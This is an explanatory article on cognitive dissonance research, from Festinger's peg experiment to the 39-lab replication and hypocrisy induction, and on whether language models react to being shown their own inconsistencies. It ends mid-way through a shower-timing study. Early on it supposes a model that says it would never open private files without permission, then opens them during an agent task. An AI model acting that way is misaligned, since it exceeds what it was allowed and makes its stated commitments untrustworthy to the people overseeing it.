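# How people and language models respond when shown their own inconsistencies

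## Cognitive dissonance and the ways of reducing it

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when things they believe or know, including what they know about their own conduct, contradict each other. The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory in 1957, and it became one of the most heavily studied in social psychology. Its central claim is that people try to relieve the discomfort by reducing the contradiction. They can change their behavior, change their view, or find an explanation that reconciles the two.

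Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models' choices do not always match the values they state when asked. For example, a model might tell a user that it would never open private files without permission, then open them when a developer gives it access to a computer and a task to finish. It is an open question what would change if someone showed the model both its statement and its action. A long history of experiments on people gives some reason for caution, because people who face a contradiction often change something other than their behavior.

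In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe Paul, who loves good food and gives his friends a passionate speech about animal welfare while eating a steak. If one of them points at his plate, he can stop eating the steak and order vegetables from now on. He can decide that animals matter less to him than he had claimed. He can reply that this steak came from a farm that treats its cattle well, that one steak makes no difference, or that the host chose the menu. He can also laugh, change the subject and forget the remark.

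### Festinger's definitions and the size of a dissonance

Festinger used "cognition" for any knowledge, opinion or belief that a person holds about the world, themselves or their own behavior. He compared cognitions two at a time, ignoring everything else the person believed. Two cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other, and irrelevant to each other if neither is true. For example, knowing how long a letter takes to cross the Atlantic by ship is irrelevant to knowing what weather suits corn in Iowa.

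"Follows" covers more than logical implication here. *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* (Tueanrat and Alamanos, 2026) lists several sources of dissonance, including cultural differences, a conflict between a particular opinion and a person's general position, and a break with past experience. The same pair of cognitions can therefore trouble one person but not another.

"Dissonance" can mean either a relation between cognitions or a psychological state, and Kaaronen (2018), in *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*, calls the split between the two a long-standing problem for dissonance theory. Anyone can check the relation by comparing two statements, but the state is harder to establish because it requires evidence that the person feels uncomfortable. This difference is large for language models, because their contradictions can be read in their output but there is no agreed way to find out whether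 anything in them resembles discomfort.

Festinger also gave dissonance a size. Take one cognition, usually about something the person has done, and collect all the others that are relevant to it. Give each a weight for its importance. Let D be the total weight of the dissonant ones and C the total weight of the consonant ones. The magnitude is then the weighted share of dissonant cognitions among all the relevant ones:

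magnitude = D / (D + C)

Some later papers, including *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020), describe the magnitude of dissonance as the proportion of dissonant to consonant cognitions, D / C. The choice of formula makes little difference to the predictions, because both figures rise and fall together.

Paul's dinner illustrates the calculation, with invented weights. His cognition "I eat steak" is dissonant with "the suffering of animals matters to me" (weight 8) and "beef production makes cattle suffer" (weight 4). It is consonant with "I love the taste" (weight 4) and "I enjoy sharing a meal with my friends" (weight 2). The dissonant weights add up to D = 12 and the consonant weights to C = 6, so the dissonant share, D/(D + C), is 12/18, or 0.67.

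| What Paul does (all numbers invented) | D | C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Stops eating meat | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Stops caring about the suffering of animals (8 drops out) | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Adds "this farm treats its cattle well" (weight 6) | 12 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Decides that the matter is less important (8 becomes 4) | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |

When Paul gives up meat, his conduct now fits his concern for animals but conflicts with his love of the taste and of shared meals, so some dissonance remains. Festinger expected that a change of behavior could remove one contradiction and create others.

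The order of the rows comes from the invented weights, not from the theory. If Paul found a justification with a weight of 18 instead of 6, the share would fall to 12/36, the same as if he had stopped eating meat. In Festinger's arithmetic, a good enough excuse relieves as much discomfort as a real change, and the effect on the animals is not counted.

Nobody can use the formula to measure dissonance in practice. Festinger conceded that a complete list of a person's cognitions is impossible to obtain, and the importance weights are no easier to get. According to *Beyond Magnitude*, a preprint on personal importance, researchers have yet to fully explore the role of importance. Experimenters can use the ratio mainly to predict which changes should reduce dissonance, but not which of those changes a given person will make.

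### Behavior, stated values and explanations

Psychologists have made several overlapping lists of the ways people reduce dissonance. Tueanrat and Alamanos report McGrath's 2017 classification, which has seven categories, some of them hard to tell apart in a single case. Paul's remark about the well-kept cattle is an example. Buttlar and colleagues treat a belief in "ethical meat" as a shift of attitude, but it would fit equally well under added justifications. It is simpler to compare people and language models by what an observer can record afterwards: what the person does on the next occasion (behavior), what the person claims to value when asked (stated values), and how the person explains the act (explanations).

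Festinger thought the simplest way to reduce dissonance was to change the behavior, as when a smoker learns that smoking is harmful and stops. Tueanrat and Alamanos add that this is difficult when the change brings pain or loss, when the person is addicted, or when a past act cannot be undone. People can also change their surroundings. Kaaronen retells Festinger's example of a man who jumps over one spot on his living-room floor for no reason, and who could resolve the contradiction by breaking a hole there. People may also go further with the behavior that caused the dissonance, which psychologists call act rationalization. In a study by Beauvois, Joule and Brunetti, smokers who had agreed to a short period without cigarettes tended to agree to a longer one afterwards, which made their earlier decision look less strange.

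A person can reduce dissonance by changing their stated values, giving up or softening the attitude that their action contradicted. Researchers have studied this response far more than any other. Kaaronen says this is because they can measure attitudes with a questionnaire before and after an experiment, while behavior is harder to observe. He stresses that Festinger's own theory was never limited to attitude change.

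Most of the remaining ways are explanations. A person can add a justification, as when the smoker looks for articles that cast doubt on the medical research. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Motive to Maintain a Consistent Self*, people usually do this when neither of the two conflicting cognitions is easy to change, adding a third that reconciles them. A person can also trivialize, by treating the act or the principle as unimportant, or deny responsibility for what happened. Tueanrat and Alamanos cite experiments by Gosling, Denizeau and Oberlé in which denying responsibility appeared to work even better than trivializing, especially when people felt shame or guilt.

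Trivializing is hard to classify because it can be either an explanation or a change in a stated value. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, an article on induced compliance (experiments in which people act against their attitude), holds that trivializing changes the meaning of the situation but not the attitude, which would make it an explanation. But a person can trivialize the principle as well as the act. If Paul says that one steak does no harm, he has explained his conduct. If he later ranks animal welfare lower among the things he cares about, he has changed a stated value, whatever he calls it.

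Some people do none of these things and instead turn their attention elsewhere or forget. Tueanrat and Alamanos describe a study by Elkin and Leippe in which dissonance declined only when participants forgot about it, not when they changed their attitude. If Paul did this, an observer who recorded his conduct, values and explanations would find no change, even though his discomfort had gone.

### Which way people choose

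Festinger did not specify when a person would prefer one way of reducing dissonance to another. He thought the choice depended on the situation, the person's personality and habits, and how strongly each cognition resisted change. A cognition strongly resists change when it reflects an obvious fact or fits with many others. Someone with food in front of them cannot easily persuade themselves that the plate is empty, so they are more likely to change a cognition that resists less. Attitudes and excuses are usually easier to change than habits.

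Simon, Greenberg and Brehm found in 1995 that people preferred trivializing to changing their attitude when the experimenters had first drawn attention to the attitude they already held. Reminding people of their principles may therefore fail to improve their conduct, because they may keep the principle and treat the act as unimportant. The same researchers suggested that people use one way of reducing dissonance at a time, whichever is most readily available. Tueanrat and Alamanos, however, point to customers who used several ways at once after a purchase they regretted.

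The published experiments don't show how often people choose each way of reducing dissonance, because most of them offer only one. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues list the common experimental designs with the outcome each usually measures. When participants write essays against their own opinion, researchers measure attitudes. In hypocrisy induction, where participants advocate something they believe in and then recall their own failures to do it, researchers measure behavior. Tueanrat and Alamanos conclude that it remains unclear whether people will change their behavior when an easier way to reduce dissonance is available. This is probably the largest gap in the human evidence on how contradictions affect behavior.

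Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues propose that all these ways of reducing dissonance serve a single purpose, which is to regulate unpleasant emotion. On that view, Paul is managing a bad feeling and will stop once it passes, whether or not his words and deeds agree. This would explain why so many weak excuses succeed. It also makes applying the theory to machines risky, because if emotion drives the process, a system without emotion might show the same contradictions but have no drive to repair them. Such a system could still change its answers after reading about a contradiction because of how it produces text.

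### How a language model takes in a contradiction

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on large amounts of text. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The text the model is given at each step is called its context window.

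In a chat, the context window holds the system prompt (standing instructions from the company or developer that runs the service), user turns (what the person types) and assistant turns (the model's own earlier replies). All of this text affects the next token, so a sentence can shift the answer even if the model did not write it. This is a context effect, and it is the main alternative explanation when a model appears to react to its own contradiction.

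Chat and agent use can involve the same weights. In a chat, the model produces text for a person to read. In agent use, a surrounding program carries out some of the output as commands, such as running code, sending a message or editing a file, and then places the result in the context window for the next step. A chat-agent gap is a difference between what a model says in conversation and what it does through such tools.

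Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. Each new session starts from the same weights and a fresh context window, so the model normally carries nothing over from the last one. Some products save notes about earlier conversations and put them into the new window. Paul will remember his friend's remark at the next dinner whether he wants to or not, but a model that has read a record of its own inconsistency will answer the next user as if it had never seen the record, unless someone supplies the text again or trains the model further.

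### Looser uses of the term

Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It defines a model's stated preferences as the principles the model gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios. A difference between the two is a say-do gap. Dissonance theory applies only when someone shows the model this gap and records how it responds.

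Several papers use "cognitive dissonance" for mismatches that the model is never shown. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers with the probabilities behind their text. The paper's first version had "cognitive dissonance" in its title, which the later version dropped, and called the two things being compared "stated answers" and "revealed beliefs". For the stated answer, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, such as the chance that two fair dice add up to 7. For the revealed belief, they gave it an unfinished sentence about the same throw and measured the probability it assigned to each possible sum as the next token. A model whose probabilities matched the odds would put about one sixth on 7 and one thirty-sixth on 2. Models often did well on the questions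 but assigned inaccurate probabilities to the outcomes. With a single fair die, for example, they tended to favor the first face.

In one case, Mondal and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. When asked in multiple-choice format for the probability of anxiety in an employee named Sam, the model selected the correct answer, 11 percent, with near certainty. In an open conversation with the same figures, it singled out anxiety and gave as its reason that anxiety was the most common of the conditions. It then contradicted this reason by calculating averages of 14.56 percent for burnout and 10.54 percent for anxiety. The researchers call this a false rationalization. It resembles Paul's excuses, but no one had challenged the model, and discomfort is not needed to explain a false reason that follows a badly chosen token.

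In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) applied the term to another mismatch. A model's answer about whether a statement is true sometimes disagrees with the result from a probe, a tool that reads an estimate of truth from the model's internal activity. The probe tends to be more accurate, which had led some researchers to conclude that models "lie". Liu and colleagues found that in many cases the probe was more accurate because it was better calibrated on questions where the answer was uncertain.

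*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) follows Festinger more closely. Its tests give models contradictory or shifting prompts and look for hedging, excessive justification and sudden changes of position, which psychologists also see in people. However, the contradiction comes from the prompt writer, and the tests never address the model's own conduct. A model that hedges may therefore be reacting to confusing instructions.

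## Experiments in which people argue against their own attitudes

Psychologists who study dissonance in the laboratory usually create the contradiction themselves. In induced compliance, which early papers called forced compliance, they get people to say or write something against their own attitude. The results show whether people come to believe what they said or wrote, but show little about how they act afterwards.

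### A dull hour and a paid lie

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, recruited 71 male psychology students at Stanford for a study supposedly about "Measures of Performance". Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it. He spent another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time, while the experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes. The researchers designed the hour to be boring so that every student would start with a somewhat negative opinion of it.

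The experimenter then told each student, falsely, that the study compared students who arrived knowing nothing about the tasks with students who had just heard, from someone posing as an earlier participant, that the tasks were fun. Students in the control group then went on to a final interview. With the others, the experimenter became hesitant and embarrassed. He said that the assistant who usually played the earlier participant could not come and that the next student was already waiting. He offered each student either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to take the assistant's place and to be on call in future.

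The young woman in the waiting room worked for the researchers. After the student praised the tasks, she said that a friend had found the experiment boring and told her to get out of it. Most students assured her that the experiment was very interesting. An interviewer who did not know the student's group then asked him to rate the experiment. The interviewer appeared to be running a separate survey for the psychology department, so the student had no obvious reason to keep up the lie.

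| Group (20 students each) | Enjoyment of the tasks (−5 to +5) | Wish to join a similar study (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for 1 dollar | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for 20 dollars | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students who received 1 dollar rated the tasks as more enjoyable than either of the other groups did, and both differences were statistically significant. They also reported a stronger desire than the other groups to join a similar study, but this result was less certain because the answers varied more.

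Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted this from the formula D/(D + C), the weighted share of dissonant cognitions. The student knows that he called the tasks fun. His knowledge that they were dull is dissonant with this, and every reason he had for saying it is consonant, including the money. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose that the dullness has a weight of 10, the experimenter's need for help 3, the 1 dollar 2 and the 20 dollars 12. The dissonant share is then 10/15, or 0.67, for the student who received 1 dollar, and 10/25, or 0.40, for the one who received 20. He cannot take back what he said, so the easiest way to reduce the dissonance is to decide that the tasks were not so bad. His attitude should change most when the payment is only just enough to get him to lie. According to Buttlar and colleagues, the reinforcement theories dominant at the time implied the opposite,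 that a larger reward would change attitudes more.

The students paid 1 dollar might have tried harder to convince the woman and convinced themselves in the process. To check this, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student was paid. The students paid 20 dollars scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including persuasiveness.

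In the interview, the students could also justify the lie by rating the research as important. The 1-dollar group rated its scientific value higher than the 20-dollar group did, but the difference was too uncertain to show whether they had used this justification as well.

This famous experiment has weaknesses. Festinger and Carlsmith did not measure students' opinions before the lie, so they inferred the change from the control group. They also discarded 11 students, seven from the 1-dollar group and four from the 20-dollar group. Some had become suspicious or had refused the job. Two told the woman that the experiment was actually boring, and another demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. Students who refuse to lie, or who admit the truth, are probably among the least likely to persuade themselves that turning pegs is fun. Discarding more students from the 1-dollar group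 may therefore have raised its average rating.

### Five explanations of the change

Festinger's explanation needs only two conflicting cognitions and the discomfort they cause, whatever the student thinks of himself. Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, thought the student's view of himself was essential. In Aronson's account, the student is disturbed because he sees himself as honest and sensible, yet has just deceived a stranger for a dollar.

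Claude Steele also traced the problem to how people see themselves, but he thought that they care about their overall sense of being good and capable. Changing an attitude is one way to protect that sense. A reminder of another value that matters to them, such as religion or family, can protect it equally well, even though the contradiction remains.

Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that inconsistency produces dissonance only if the student believes that he freely did something with a bad result and is responsible for it. In the peg experiment, the bad result is that a woman now expects an interesting hour. Buttlar and colleagues apply the same conditions to Paul, the animal lover with the steak. He would feel dissonance only if he chose the meal, believed that eating meat harms animals and did not blame someone else for the harm.

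Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, developed in the 1960s, proposes that people often work out their own attitudes as they would a stranger's, by looking at what they did and under what circumstances. Someone who praises a task for 1 dollar probably means it, while someone who does so for 20 dollars may just want the money. The student draws the same conclusion about himself, and discomfort plays no part in the explanation. This theory is the easiest of the five to apply to a language model, because a model can draw inferences from its own earlier statements in its context window, whether or not it has feelings.

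All these theories can explain why the smaller payment changed attitudes more. They differ over what should prevent the change.

| Theory | The attitude should change little or not at all when |
|---|---|
| Festinger | the person has strong outside reasons for the act |
| Aronson | the person already had a low opinion of their own honesty or competence |
| Steele | the person first affirms another value that is important to them |
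| Cooper and Fazio | the act harms nobody, or the person had no choice |
| Bem | the circumstances explain the act (relieving discomfort should make no difference) |

The clearest way to test Bem's explanation against the others is to change what people believe about their discomfort. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants an inert pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. They told some participants that the pill would make them tense and others that it would relax them. Participants who could blame their tension on the pill did not show the usual change of attitude, while those who expected to feel relaxed changed more than usual. If people only inferred their attitudes from their essays, what they were told about the pill should not have mattered. The experiment became standard evidence that discomfort causes the change, and researchers later used the same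 method to study hypocrisy.

It was also very small, with 70 participants in seven conditions, or about ten in each, according to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Brain imaging offers some further support. In *Neural activity predicts attitude change in cognitive dissonance* (2009), people lay in an uncomfortable scanner and argued that it was pleasant. Dissonance engaged two regions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, and activity there predicted attitude change. Both regions respond to many things besides discomfort, so the scans alone cannot show what the participants felt.

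Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed a compromise in 1977, in which Bem is right when people argue for a position close to their own and dissonance theory is right when they argue for one they would normally reject. This seems plausible, but the experiment behind it had only 48 participants in six conditions.

The disputes among the discomfort theories also rest on similarly small samples. Steele and Liu found in 1983 that people changed their attitudes less after affirming an important value. Sleegers and colleagues list two of Steele and Liu's studies, one with 76 participants in six conditions and one with 24 in four. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues challenged Cooper and Fazio in 1996, reporting that attitudes could change even when people saw no bad result and did not feel responsible for one. Two of their experiments had 20 and 22 participants.

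### A replication in 39 laboratories

After the 1960s, most experimenters stopped varying the payment and varied choice instead. They asked all participants to write an essay against their own view, but reminded only some that they could refuse. In theory, following an order gives people an excuse, as the 20 dollars did, so they should feel less dissonance and change their attitude less.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the design on a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had 30 students write about an alcohol ban on campus. The students who had freely agreed to support the ban, against their own view, changed their attitudes much more than the others. The effect size was d = 2.40, where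 d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.45.

In the replication, 37 of the laboratories asked students for their opinions at least a week before the main session. The topic was nearly always a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. In the main session, each student read on a computer that a university committee was considering a substantial rise. Students in two of the three conditions read that the committee had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favor.

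In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told the student to begin. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary, asked whether the student was willing and handed over a form to sign. Students in the third condition had the same freedom to refuse but wrote about other topics that a future committee might study. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs and then rated their support for higher fees from 1 to 9.

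| Average rating | Argued for the rise, high choice | Argued for the rise, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before the essay (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after the essay (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

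Students who had a choice ended up no more favorable to higher fees than students who did not. The difference in their ratings after the essay was d = −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), and the difference in change since the earlier survey was d = 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11). The first comparison covers the 3,822 students who remained after exclusions for reasons such as guessing the purpose of the study or planning to leave the university. Usable ratings from both sessions came from 2,724 students.

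Vaidis and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of choice as small as d = 0.20, so they would almost certainly have found one close to the size earlier experiments reported. The result did not change when they excluded students who had refused to write or had ignored the instructions, and it did not vary significantly between laboratories.

Arguing for the rise made students slightly more favorable to it than writing the neutral essay did, by d = 0.26 in the ratings afterwards and d = 0.31 in the change since the survey. Their average rating after the essay was 2.60 on a scale where 9 meant strong agreement, so most still opposed the rise. The students who wrote about other topics also became more favorable, by 0.47 points, perhaps because they were answering the question a second time or had just read that a committee was considering the idea. Only about half of the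 one-point change among students who argued for higher fees can therefore come from making that argument.

### What could have caused the half-point shift

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect of the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, because students who wrote something inconsistent with their views changed those views.

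But this result fits the broad idea of dissonance better than it fits the 1959 reasoning. Festinger and Carlsmith counted pressure to comply among the consonant cognitions, so students who were told to write should have felt less dissonance and changed their attitudes less. The result is even harder to reconcile with Cooper and Fazio's theory, in which choice is a condition of dissonance. It also conflicts with Bem's theory, because an essay written on instruction is poor evidence of what the writer thinks, and a student reasoning as Bem described should have given it less weight.

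Vaidis and colleagues discuss a simpler explanation, self-persuasion. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. This would happen whether or not they felt free to refuse, which matches the data. Self-persuasion requires no discomfort, so something like it could also occur in a language model such as GPT-4o, which researchers have since given a similar essay task.

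Vaidis and colleagues think the students' feelings are evidence against both Bem's explanation and self-persuasion, because neither involves discomfort. Students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.22 in the high-choice condition) and considerably more conflict (d = 0.58). But people can feel uncomfortable while writing something they disagree with and change their minds for another reason.

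In the high-choice condition, the students who felt most uncomfortable were less favorable to higher fees than the others. If discomfort had caused the change in attitude, they should have become the most favorable. This does not refute Festinger, because the researchers asked about feelings only after the attitude rating, and by then a change of attitude might already have relieved the discomfort. The students who most hated the idea of higher fees may also have felt the most conflict and changed their minds the least. The replication therefore shows that discomfort accompanies writing this kind of essay, but not that it changes anyone's attitude.

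### Whether the students felt free to refuse

Several psychologists have defended the older findings by questioning how well the experimenters manipulated choice. Sleegers and colleagues, several of whom worked on the replication, summarize the objections and answer them. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice condition rated their freedom at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. If so, both groups had a reason to change their attitudes, and the lack of a difference between them is unsurprising.

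Pauer, Linne and Erb suggested that circumstances have changed since the 1980s. Participants now read consent forms that stress their right to withdraw, and people constantly make small choices such as accepting cookies on a website. Participants may therefore no longer feel compelled when an experimenter doesn't remind them that they have a choice. Pauer and colleagues also reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

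Sleegers and colleagues accept that felt choice was higher in their study than in most earlier ones. But in published ratings from earlier experiments, they found nine studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer than theirs, yet which still reported support for dissonance theory. They also warn that the reanalysis is correlational. Students with strong views on fees may have felt less free while writing and also been less likely to change their minds. In the neutral condition, students who felt freer were less favorable to higher fees, which dissonance theory does not explain.

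The two objections are also hard to reconcile. The reminder raised felt freedom by about two points on a nine-point scale, but attitudes did not change with it. To explain this, one has to assume that dissonance reaches full strength at a moderate level of freedom, so that more freedom adds nothing. But the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues depends on attitudes changing steadily as people feel freer. If greater freedom caused that change, two extra points should have produced at least some of it. An experiment with a group that felt unable to refuse could resolve the question, though modern ethical rules would make it difficult to run.

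The quality of the older evidence weakens the defense further. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, none of which were preregistered, so no researchers had publicly committed to an analysis in advance. The largest averaged 70 participants per condition, and many had around ten, compared with 1,274 in the replication. Small experiments can produce very large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than experiments that find no effect. This may be why the published effects were much larger than any the 39 laboratories found.

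The replication paid nobody to lie, so it did not test the peg experiment itself. Sleegers and colleagues say they set out to test one widely used method, not to disprove the theory. Some psychologists are instead looking for evidence outside the laboratory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint commentary on the replication, discusses studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing, as well as new archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which Festinger and two colleagues described a group that expected the world to end.

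### Whether people must remember what they did

Festinger's and Bem's theories both seem to require that a person remember the act. In Festinger's theory, the student has to connect his discomfort to the lie before he can do anything about the discomfort. In Bem's, he has to recall the lie to infer an attitude from it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested whether this memory is necessary with 12 patients whose brain damage left them with little ability to form new memories, and 12 people of similar age without amnesia.

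In the free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people choose between two things they like about equally instead of writing an essay. Afterwards they tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before, a change called the spread. Dissonance theorists explain the spread as relief from the discomfort of giving something up.

Participants ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. The experimenter then showed them two pairs of the prints and asked which pair they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained the prints they had ranked 6th and 12th. After a few minutes of listing city names, they ranked all the prints again. Finally, they tried to say which prints they had chosen and which they had rejected.

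The patients' rankings spread by 2.33 places and those of the participants without amnesia by 1.98, a difference well within chance. The participants without amnesia correctly sorted 91 percent of the prints they recognized from the choice into chosen and rejected, while the patients sorted 44 percent correctly, no better than guessing. Lieberman and colleagues then repeated the task with 32 Harvard students, half of whom had to count low tones while they chose and ranked. Counting halved the number of prints students could later identify but hardly changed the spread, which was 1.35 places with the tones and 1.32 without.

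Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change an attitude to fit their behavior without remembering the behavior or thinking hard about it. They acknowledged that the patients might have changed their preferences at the moment of choosing, while they still remembered the choice. In that case, the patients' brains kept the new preference after the memory of the choice was gone. A language model in ordinary use cannot keep a new preference in this way, because its weights do not change between sessions.

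Later work has undermined the amnesia result. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the free-choice method can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change, because a ranking is an imprecise measure of what someone likes. If a person ranks two prints about equally and then picks one, they probably liked it more all along, though the first ranking didn't reflect this. A second ranking is likely to be more accurate, with the chosen print higher and the rejected one lower. Lieberman and colleagues had included a second set of 15 prints as a comparison, and its rankings barely changed. But the participants never chose between those prints, so this comparison could not reveal the problem.

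Researchers can correct for this by having some people rate everything twice before they choose. The choice cannot have caused any spread between those two ratings, so researchers can compare that spread with the one they find when the choice comes between the two ratings. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, did this with ratings of holiday destinations. Like Lieberman and colleagues, they found a large spread in patients with memory problems. But for choices the patients had forgotten, the spread was no larger than in ratings made before any choice. Only remembered choices changed preferences, both in people with memory problems and in those without.

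Brain scans of 20 healthy volunteers were consistent with this result. When the volunteers rated the destinations again, the left hippocampus, a region involved in recalling past events, was more active for choices they later remembered, but only if they had made the choice before the second rating.

Chammat and colleagues take this as evidence that remembering the choice causes the change. Because they controlled for the statistical artifact, their study is the stronger of the two on whether forgotten choices have any effect. Their causal claim is less secure, because paying more attention to a choice may produce both the memory and the change. Their 12 patients had mild cognitive impairment, while Lieberman's had Korsakoff's syndrome or damage to the medial temporal lobe. Neither group of researchers asked anyone to argue against their own view, and Chammat and colleagues say the role of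 memory in induced compliance still needs a direct test.

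## Experiments that remind people of their own hypocrisy

People often fail to do things they sincerely support. Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, cite a 1972 study in which Leonard Bickman interviewed 500 people about litter. Of these, 94 percent favored removing it, but only 2 percent picked up the litter he had planted outside.

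Induced compliance works by getting people to argue for something they oppose, so it is of little use when people already hold the right attitude but don't act on it. In the early 1990s, Elliot Aronson and his colleagues in California developed hypocrisy induction for such cases. The experimenter gets participants to urge others to do something worthwhile and reminds the participants of times when they failed to do it themselves.

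The two methods leave people with different things to change. The student who praised the peg task for 1 dollar could not take back his lie, but he had formed his opinion of the task only an hour earlier, so he changed that. Someone who has just told teenagers on video to use condoms would find it much harder to change their opinion, because they held it before the experiment and have now defended it in public. They also cannot undo their past failures to use condoms, but they can still use them in the future, so their behavior is easier to change.

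Hypocrisy induction makes it harder for people to give up an attitude they have expressed, but it doesn't prevent excuses. If Paul's friends filmed his speech on animal welfare for a local school and then asked him to list the steaks he had eaten that month, he could hardly disown the speech. He could order vegetables that night, but he could also say that the steaks came from a good farm.

### Four groups and one prediction

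The standard experiment varies whether people advocate the behavior and whether they are reminded of their own failures to practice it. This 2 × 2 design gives four groups.

| | Reminder of own failures | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Urges others to act | Hypocrisy group | Advocacy only |
| Does not urge others | Reminder only | Control group |

Aronson predicted dissonance only in the hypocrisy group. In his account, people want to see themselves as honest, and only this group has to face that they do not practice what they preach. People who only give the speech can avoid thinking about their own conduct, while those who only recall their failures may feel careless but have not told anyone else how to behave.

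Festinger's original theory is less clear about whether the speech is necessary. Someone who supports condom use and remembers not using one already holds two dissonant cognitions, whether or not they have given a speech. If a reminder alone changed people's behavior, that would count against Aronson's version of the theory but not Festinger's.

To test Aronson's prediction, researchers look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one step depends on the other. Let H, R, A and C be the average results of the hypocrisy, reminder-only, advocacy-only and control groups. The interaction is then

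(H − R) − (A − C)

The first bracket is the effect of advocacy on people who also get a reminder, and the second is its effect on people who don't. If advocacy and the reminder encourage people independently, the brackets will be about equal and the interaction will be close to zero. If Aronson's account is right, the first bracket must be much larger than the second.

### Speeches about condoms

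Aronson, Fried and Stone first tried the method on college students in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (1991). Dickerson and colleagues describe the procedure. Every student wrote a speech in favor of using condoms every time they had sex. Half only rehearsed the arguments, while the other half recorded the speech on video, believing that high school students would see it as part of an AIDS prevention program. The researchers also reminded half the students of occasions when they had not used a condom.

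The students who recorded the speech and received the reminder showed less denial than the control groups and a stronger intention to use condoms. Every student had written a speech, so thinking up good arguments cannot explain the difference between the groups. This makes self-persuasion, the simplest explanation of the essay experiments, less convincing here. But the students only reported their intentions, and a student who has just lectured teenagers on camera may feel obliged to say the right thing.

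Jeff Stone, Aronson and others therefore repeated the experiment and gave the students a chance to buy condoms at a large discount. According to Dickerson and colleagues, 83 percent of the hypocrisy group bought some, significantly more than in any of the other three groups. The experiment, published in 1994, remains the best-known evidence that hypocrisy induction changes behavior.

Buying condoms is different from using them, and researchers cannot observe use, so follow-up studies have had to ask participants about it. The results have been less encouraging. In the early 1990s, 171 undergraduates went through a version of the same 2 × 2 design and reported their risky sexual behavior again a month later. Those who had both endorsed safe sex and recalled their own lapses had not reduced their risks more than the others. *Hypocrisy Induction to Increase College Students' Condom Use* (Benson,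 2015) reports two studies, one in person and one online. In both, students in the hypocrisy group were more motivated than the control group to practice safe sex a month later, but their condom use had not increased. Benson's work is an undergraduate thesis, so it deserves less weight than a large published trial, but it did measure condom use, which the earlier experiments were meant to increase.

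### Timing showers at a swimming pool

Dickerson and colleagues chose a behavior they could observe directly. During a drought, the University of California at Santa Cruz was urging everyone on campus to save water. A student posing as a member of the campus water conservation office stopped 80 women on their way from the swimming pool to the showers. All 80 said they favored saving water.

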